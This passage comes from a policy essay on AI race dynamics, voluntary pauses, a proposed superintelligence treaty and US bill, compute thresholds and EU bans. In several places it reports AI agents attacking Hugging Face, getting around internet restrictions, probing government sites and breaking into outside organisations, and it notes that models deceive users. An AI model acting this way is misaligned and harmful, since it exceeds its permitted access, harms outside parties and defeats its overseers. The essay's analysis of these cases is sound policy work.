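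The danger in this model rises with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It falls when teams differ widely in skill, because a leader who is far ahead can be careful and still win. It also rises when teams know more about each other's abilities, since a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to take less care. The real industry looks like the dangerous case, in which teams are closely matched. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

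An example with two firms and invented numbers can illustrate the choice to stop altogether. If only one firm races and nothing goes wrong, it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each gains 50. If both stop, each gains 20 from the models it already has. In a catastrophe, each firm loses 1,000, whoever caused it. The chance of catastrophe is *p*, which we assume for now is the same whether one firm races or both do.

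If the other firm has stopped, continuing is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*, and stopping is worth 20. Continuing is therefore better only if *p* is below 80/1,100, or about 7.3 percent. If the other firm is racing, stopping is worth −1,000*p* and racing is worth 50(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, which is higher whenever *p* is below 1. The table shows what each combination is worth to one firm.

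| Chance of catastrophe | Both stop | It races, the other stops | Both race | It stops, the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 percent** | 20 | 89 | 39.5 | −10 |
| **5 percent** | 20 | 45 | −2.5 | −50 |
| **10 percent** | 20 | −10 | −55 | −100 |

At 1 percent both firms prefer the race. At 5 percent both would be better off if they both stopped, but each would do better still by continuing after the other had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement needs a penalty for cheating. At 10 percent a firm that breaks the agreement hurts itself, so mutual stopping is stable. Mutual racing is stable too, because neither firm gains by being the only one to stop. Penalties then matter less than good evidence that the other firm has stopped.

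Revenue figures bear on safety partly because a firm's incentive to continue depends as much on the size of the prize as on the risk. If winning alone were worth 1,000 instead of 100, a firm whose rival had stopped would gain by continuing even if the chance of catastrophe were as high as 49 percent.

Differences of opinion make things worse, because the most optimistic firm decides whether everyone races. If one firm thinks the chance of catastrophe is 3 percent and the other thinks it's 10, the first will race whatever the second does. Knowing this, the second will race too, even though it considers the race a disaster.

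### Does the incentive depend on beliefs about risk?

Grace argues that people who call AI an arms race have usually assumed it is one without showing it. She compares three games. In the first, an ordinary arms race, building weapons uses up one unit, and whoever has more weapons takes the other side's ten units, so each side should build. In the second, everyone loses everything if anyone builds, so no sensible player builds, whatever the others do.

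In her third game, building destroys everyone half the time and otherwise works like the arms race. If the opponent holds back, building is worth −1 on average and not building is worth 0, so the player should hold back too. If the opponent builds, joining in is worth −6 and staying out is worth −10, so the player should build. With her payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile at a 45 percent chance of doom, compared with 7 percent in the example with two firms. Neither number describes real companies, but for them too, a change in people's beliefs can turn a race into a situation where everyone would rather stop, even if no one becomes less selfish.

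If that is right, spreading good information about the danger could partly replace a treaty. Grace points out that people everywhere avoid eating sand without an agreement, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. She cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. Some people inside the companies are more worried. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to a New York Times report that The Irish Times carried in September.

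One reply, which Grace attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that pressure to slow down mostly affects careful developers, so reckless ones build powerful AI first. Friends of hers argued more subtly that if someone will build powerful AI anyway, and humanity has some chance of surviving it, it matters a great deal whose values the AI serves. They thought this may justify a race that will probably end badly.

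She answers with a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half the benefit of one side's safety work goes to the other. In one example, the opponent puts everything into speed, and AI that nobody has made safe has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom. Even then, the best choice is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning. That makes the probable winner half as safe as it could be, which is worth more than a chance of winning with unsafe AI. She claims only that the model is better than the intuition that one must race, not that it is good.

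The two-firm example gives a similar result if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose one firm racing means a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The other firm should then stay out, even though its rival is racing, if joining would raise the chance above about 14 percent. It is hard to know whether one more frontier company adds that much danger. Anthropic's founders have long thought that a careful company can reduce the danger.

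Amodei (2026) accepts much of what Grace says about risk but, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to develop it first, he expects great benefits, and he believes it's possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the example's terms, he thinks careful work can lower *p* enough to make continuing worthwhile.

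The weakest part of Grace's argument is probably her confidence that good information will lead people to agree. Companies and their investors earn money by believing that the risk is manageable, and they won't get a clear refutation until something has gone badly wrong. An executive who hopes AI will extend his own life may also accept a risk that most people would refuse on behalf of their grandchildren.

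### Pauses before the autumn of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and called for governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer adopted the pause, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

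Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this promise, a change the newsletter Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This follows the logic of the two-firm example, since a firm without a lead loses most by stopping alone.

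In July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (later training on graded tasks) of its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered only the part meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after that run restarted, OpenAI began rolling out its new flagship model.

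After its models broke into outside organisations during tests, Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations that involved outside systems and suspended the riskier exercises in its reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had also kept a model called Mythos from general release between February and June, and Amodei later said this probably lost the company much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

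OpenAI's second pause was broader. In late September it said it would halt "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. "Inference with tool-use" means running a model that can operate other software. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the decision to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links it to earlier incidents. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved another model planned for release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

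These pauses show that companies will stop some work without waiting for their rivals, at least after their own systems have caused trouble. They are weak evidence that companies would stop because of a danger that hasn't appeared yet. In each case the company decided what to stop and when it had done enough to resume.

### Amodei's call to slow down, and the law on agreements

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a phrase also used in an open letter from AI company employees. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a more capable swarm of agents with the wrong goals might do. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with an employee's access, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and the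 United States to seek an understanding with China. He said this did not mean halting training.

Rivals quickly agreed, at least in words. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delaying only public release would change Amodei's proposal considerably, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

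The governments were less friendly. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times newspaper described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. If every company stopped where it is, the leader would give up less than its followers. That gives rivals a reason to distrust Anthropic's proposal to slow down, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

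Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, The Irish Times reported, citing two people who attended. Two people also told the newspaper that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. Since the Sherman Act of 1890, American law has forbidden agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements among competitors to limit what they produce, which a joint promise to delay new models closely resembles.

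Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the association could not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition was unsafe. AI companies could try to distinguish their case, for example by agreeing on a technical safety standard instead of a date, but they would still face legal risk.

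Antitrust law isn't an obstacle for a company that pauses on its own or because a law requires it to. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. It's unclear how much the fear of antitrust law has kept the companies from agreeing to pause. They also had share offerings to prepare, and a company that doesn't want to stop can use a legal obstacle as an excuse.

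### Since October

Anthropic let evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices in October. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others,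 including some who lead capabilities work, are to follow.

Amodei also announced a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. METR had found earlier in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

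Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly small. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. Even if dangerous capabilities are six model generations away once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, waiting 14 days at each generation would add only 84 days.

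Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, so nobody can check that the delay happened. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Lying in the prospectus would have been legally dangerous, so the delay was probably real, but it cost the company no sales that autumn. Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

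Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but a widely followed stock index was adding them that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show whether investors saw the delay as costly. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. According to a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Customers therefore had plenty of new models to choose from despite Anthropic's pause, but those models were presumably in preparation long before, so their release doesn't show that Google sped up because Anthropic slowed down.

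Anthropic has no plans to slow down much further on its own. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that, apart from letting evaluators in, it will pace its work only if the whole industry does. The measures of 30 November go somewhat further, but Amodei presented them as experiments and asked Congress for rules that bind everyone. He wants a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an expert agency could extend, and regulators with the power to block training or release when the risk is unacceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that states should remain free to make stricter laws, but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of an AI video company, objects that the plan puts great trust in the officials who would hold this power, and that rules written for companies with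 large legal teams tend to protect those companies.

Amodei wants a law because a single company that refuses to follow safety rules could endanger the public, however careful the others are. He compares the rules he wants to those for aircraft and medicines, which manufacturers have to follow whether or not their competitors do.

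## What a full ban on advanced AI would forbid, and who would enforce it

Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block a training run they consider too dangerous. A full ban would forbid all runs above a certain size, so regulators would not have to judge each one. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty along these lines in November 2025. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would bind only the United States. Both proposals limit computation, but the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Simple arithmetic suggests that any ban lasting many years would have to restrict such research too.

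### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence anywhere in the world. They expect companies to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to give it goals that are safe for humans. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that runs the agreement, and other powerful states could join later. They want a small council so that it can change the rules quickly, which means most countries would have to obey limits they had little part in setting.

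Anyone could train a model using up to 10^22 operations without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval and inspectors would monitor the run. Larger runs would be illegal. Some existing models took more than that to train, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

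To enforce the limit, police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.

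Scher and colleagues argue that governments could not ignore old chips, even though new ones will soon vastly outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden cluster large enough to train a superintelligence would be just as dangerous however much hardware the rest of the world had bought. They also doubt that voluntary registration would work, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

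The coalition would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that refused to join. If any country worked towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms control agreements. Those interventions have included sabotage and air strikes, so a government that signs the treaty should consider whether it would use them against a data centre.

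The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it, including a safety research field with a years-long record of solving problems, broad agreement that its methods work, and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot, but they want an agreement that can last longer if the problem proves harder. They accept that the halt would have large drawbacks. People would lose benefits from better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets.

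They also admit that governments don't yet have the political will to sign such a treaty, so they propose adopting it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions later, much as arms control agreements have developed. But waiting makes the treaty harder to enforce, because more chips spread around the world and governments may build secret data centres. The draft concentrates on training, but the paper says that governments would also have to control the use of any model that could do a substantial part of AI research. METR's finding that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI's help suggests that a treaty signed now might need such controls from the start.

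### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Act would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy superintelligence. Its sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition arguably covered models already on sale. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill they introduced on 23 September covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

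The Act would also pause development of "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). This would give the president a lot of control over how long it lasts. The president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would write weak rules.

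After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying a superintelligence might be impossible, since a system able to disempower humanity could probably prevent officials from deleting it, so in practice the department would have to find and stop a project before it produced one.

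For this reason, the most useful part of the Act may be its treatment of what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Casar told reporters that the bill would ban systems that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign, which would be a milder rule. The ban on deception could apply widely, because current models sometimes deceive their users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. If courts applied the ban literally, it might outlaw models that millions of people use every day, while a looser reading would require someone to decide how much deception to allow.

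A person who broke the law or tried to evade it could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which would force it to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Prison is probably the stronger deterrent for individual researchers, since their skills would easily get them another job if their employer closed.

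### The threshold in chips and days

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, but during training it often waits for data and for other chips, so a realistic rate is about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The treaty's upper limit is ten times lower, so 1,000 chips would reach it in the same time. The 16 chips that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility would need about five years to reach it. So the limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training, because anyone who keeps to 16 chips would find it very hard to do that much training.

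Both limits weaken over time because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues assume that it falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows what a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need in later years at that rate, or if the factor were six, and how many chips could do the training in 29 days.

| Years from now | Operations needed, falling threefold a year | Chips | Operations needed, falling sixfold a year | Chips |
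|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10^25 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 10,000 |
| **1** | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,300 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1,700 |
| **2** | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 280 |
| **3** | 3.7 × 10^23 | 370 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 46 |
| **5** | 4.1 × 10^22 | 41 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1 or 2 |

At the slower rate, a developer could train this model under the treaty with approval after a little over two years, and without approval after about six years. At the faster rate, the waits would be about 15 months and four years.

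The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues compared how well models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months, which is equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year. Amodei guessed fourfold a year in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Sixfold is therefore a pessimistic assumption, though perhaps not an absurd one now that AI does some of the research.

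However, all these estimates come from years when developers could run larger and larger experiments. The value of some improvements only becomes clear in big training runs, so a cap on training would probably slow the discovery of better methods, though nobody knows by how much.

A law can allow for this by letting officials change the threshold. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 defined an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations but let a cabinet secretary propose a new definition. The treaty's thresholds can also be changed. But each time a threshold was lowered, smaller groups of chips would come under supervision, and more of those groups would belong to universities and ordinary businesses.

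### Why a long ban would restrict research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a ban has to stop the search for better methods as well as large training runs. Otherwise, as methods improved, authorities would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and home computers could eventually become dangerous. They aren't sure that anyone could monitor home computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try. The problem might arrive quickly. Today, the 16 chips the treaty allows would need five years to train a model at its upper limit. If methods improved threefold each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 67 days. With sixfold annual improvement, they could do it in about eight days.

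Steady progress gives governments time to react, but a sudden improvement might not. According to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that researchers might discover a different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips. Controls on large data centres would do little to stop such an approach.

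The treaty would therefore prohibit research that advances general AI capabilities or makes violations harder to detect. It would exempt specific applications, such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers, and restrict training runs between the two thresholds to approved methods. A new algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think this enforcement is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

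A ban on research would have to cover publication too, because one person's paper could help thousands of others. Existing papers would stay public, but after the treaty took effect, researchers would have to keep new discoveries secret or avoid making them.

The restriction probably couldn't be as narrow as Scher and colleagues hope, because a method that makes medical models cheaper to train will often do the same for general ones. They concede that the rule may have to be somewhat broad within AI, but hope it will do negligible damage to other fields. Biology and physics now depend on machine learning, so some damage to them seems likely.

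The American bill might avoid the problem if its pause were short, but its prohibition on superintelligence is permanent and would have to remain effective through decades of improvements in algorithms. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill contains no ban on publishing research. The department could deal with some of the effects of these improvements by looking for dangerous capabilities in smaller models, but only if it found out about those models in time.

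### Vague definitions, state power and countries outside

The Act's permanent ban depends on comparing a machine with humans, which is hard to do in court. Officials would have to decide which tasks count, how many make up "most domains", and whether to compare the machine with an average person or the best expert in each field. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that they would have to decide when improvements across many abilities become unacceptable.

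A company also can't test a model's abilities before training it, so it might create a superintelligence by accident and learn only afterwards that it had broken the law. Supporters of the Act can answer that companies would have to submit plans in advance, and that the department could stop development well before that point. A compute threshold is clearer, because a company can calculate how much compute a training run will use before starting it. But compute is only a rough measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. Using a compute threshold to decide who needs permission, and tests to decide who gets it, seems better than relying on either alone.

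A second objection is that a ban would give governments the powers of a police state, because they would track chips, monitor training and watch scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear facilities. They suggest limiting the new powers by defining them narrowly, using them openly and sharing control among several countries.

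That reply should persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is fifty years away would expect decades of surveillance to bring very little benefit. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect because far more people train models than handle enriched uranium, and inspectors would sometimes have to read programmers' code to tell a legal experiment from an illegal one.

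Freedom of inquiry raises similar difficulties. Scher and colleagues cite American legal restrictions on publishing nuclear weapons research as a precedent, but those restrictions haven't always worked. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. AI researchers share results online within hours, so a censor would have even less time to act. A rule against doing certain experiments may be easier to defend than a rule against writing about them, though a long ban would probably need both.

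A ban would also have to deal with countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, without any enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. They believe the two countries together could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions if necessary.

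Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much further a follower would have to go to reach superintelligence after catching up with a halted leader. But the six-month estimate shows why many people dislike a pause that starts in one country. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Act would direct the government to seek an agreement and use export controls in the meantime, but the pause would not depend on other countries agreeing.

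### What happens when a ban ends

Progress could build up during a ban and take effect all at once when the ban ends. Suppose a ban on large training runs lasts five years but lets chip makers and researchers carry on. Suppose also that the same money buys 40 percent more computation each year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year. After five years, the same money would buy about 5.4 times as much computation, and the algorithms would be 243 times as efficient. As soon as the ban ended, a developer could spend its old budget on a training run effectively about 1,300 times as large as its last one.

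Without the ban, the same growth would have come in steps of about 4.2-fold a year. Researchers could have studied each new model before the next appeared, and the public could have adapted gradually. A sudden jump when the ban ended might be more dangerous, particularly if every company rushed to use its new freedom at once.

The calculation is a good argument against a ban on large training runs alone, but a weaker one against the treaty, because if the treaty also stopped the research, only the 5.4-fold improvement in hardware would remain. The treaty's drafters also suggest making a globally monitored project a condition for ending the halt, to prevent a race as soon as it ends. The Act replaces its pause with a system of charters that would let the department raise the permitted level in steps. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has described a similar approach, in which limits on AI's intelligence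 rise gradually as safety techniques improve.

The worst design would be a pause that ends on a fixed date with nothing to replace it. Even a good design could fail if a government lost patience and left early. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. A country that had kept its chips and best researchers could advance quickly after leaving.

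### Support and opposition by December 2026

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 and signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and strong public support for doing it. This proposal is closer to the treaty than to the Act, because the ban could later be lifted.

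About two-thirds of Americans think there is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll cited in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). People who worry about this risk may still prefer safety tests to a ban, or want their own country to build superintelligence before a rival does.

The November midterm results are poor evidence of support for a national ban. Voters passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centres, and Sanders called the votes "an unmistakable message". Gallup also found that 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area. But local campaigns against data centres are mostly about electricity bills and noise, and someone who votes to keep a data centre out of town may be happy to use a model trained in another state.

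They may still help Sanders find allies. He and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, have both campaigned against data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Some employees of AI companies also support Sanders's bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes two of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Both men were still working at their companies, and they may think a law would achieve more than resigning, since it would also stop the people who disagree with them.

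Some people who worry about superintelligence do not support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which is much less than a ban.

When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, Republicans controlled Congress and the bill had little chance of passing. In early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, and he plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but many of them may prefer ordinary regulation. Even if the bill passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

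Trump has shown no sign of changing his mind. At the United Nations in September, he said that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The treaty, with its council and international inspectors, resembles the kind of scheme he rejected. The next day, Sanders urged him to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on limits that would include a ban on superintelligence.

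China's attitude is less clear. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The Global Times' hostile response to Amodei's essay suggests that Chinese officials may see an American call for restraint as an attempt to protect America's lead. A treaty that gave China an equal place on the council and made American companies stop on the same day as Chinese ones would be a different offer from Amodei's, but neither government has proposed one.

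## Limits on particular sectors and uses

A limit by sector or use doesn't restrict training, unlike the treaty and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Suppose a state forbids clinics to give patients an AI diagnosis that no doctor has checked. A patient or nurse who sees a clinic break this law can report it. The medical board, which already inspects clinics and can take away their licences, can enforce the law without counting chips or understanding how the developer trained the model.

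Legislatures have passed many limits of this kind, but the clinic is an easier case than some of them. Under some of these laws, people harmed by a breach may never learn that anyone used AI on them. Some also bind the company that sells the system, because the system's users are too numerous or too hard to find.

### The European Union's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) describes the first eight bans, which took effect in February 2025. Organisations may not, for example, use AI to detect emotions at work or school, scrape faces from the internet to build a recognition database, or rank people as likely fraudsters using unrelated personal data. A company that breaks one of these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever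 is higher.

Several of the bans have exceptions. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, but they may use it to support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime. The ban on using AI to read employees' emotions has an exception for medical and safety reasons, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*.

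The EU AI Act bars police from identifying people live from cameras in public places, except in cases such as a specific terrorist threat. The ban does not cover searching recorded footage for a face, which the Act classes as a "high-risk" use and allows under certain conditions. The EU has postponed those conditions by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

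In July 2026 the EU added two more bans to the Act, after Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, produced sexualised images of real people. Since 2 December, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. It was difficult to decide how to treat ordinary image generators, which users can sometimes get to produce such images.

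The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), forbids a company to sell a system meant for making this material. It also forbids selling a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces the material without much technical modification, if the company has not taken adequate measures to prevent this. A business that uses the system breaks the ban only if it makes the material on purpose. The law's preamble adds that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" involved. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains that a system's capability alone does not put its maker in breach.

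Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to design the EU's ban on nudify apps, said he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it", according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Sadia Berdaï, who works on AI at Luxembourg's data protection authority, said the rules concern a system's purpose and use rather than the technology, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). The text of the Act supports Berdaï's description. The ban does not cover people who use such an app privately, because the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional activity, so only other laws, such as criminal law, can apply to them.

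Enforcement started slowly. On the ban's first day, the European Commission used its powers under a different law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still open that day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico.

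One day is too short to judge a ban. A more serious problem is that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator for the AI Act 15 months after the deadline for appointing one, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. National authorities enforce the new ban and most of the older ones. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the new rule to at least make large companies think more about safeguards. That seems likely, since they have revenue in Europe and the EU can fine them, whereas the owner of an anonymous website abroad has much less to lose.

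### Police facial recognition

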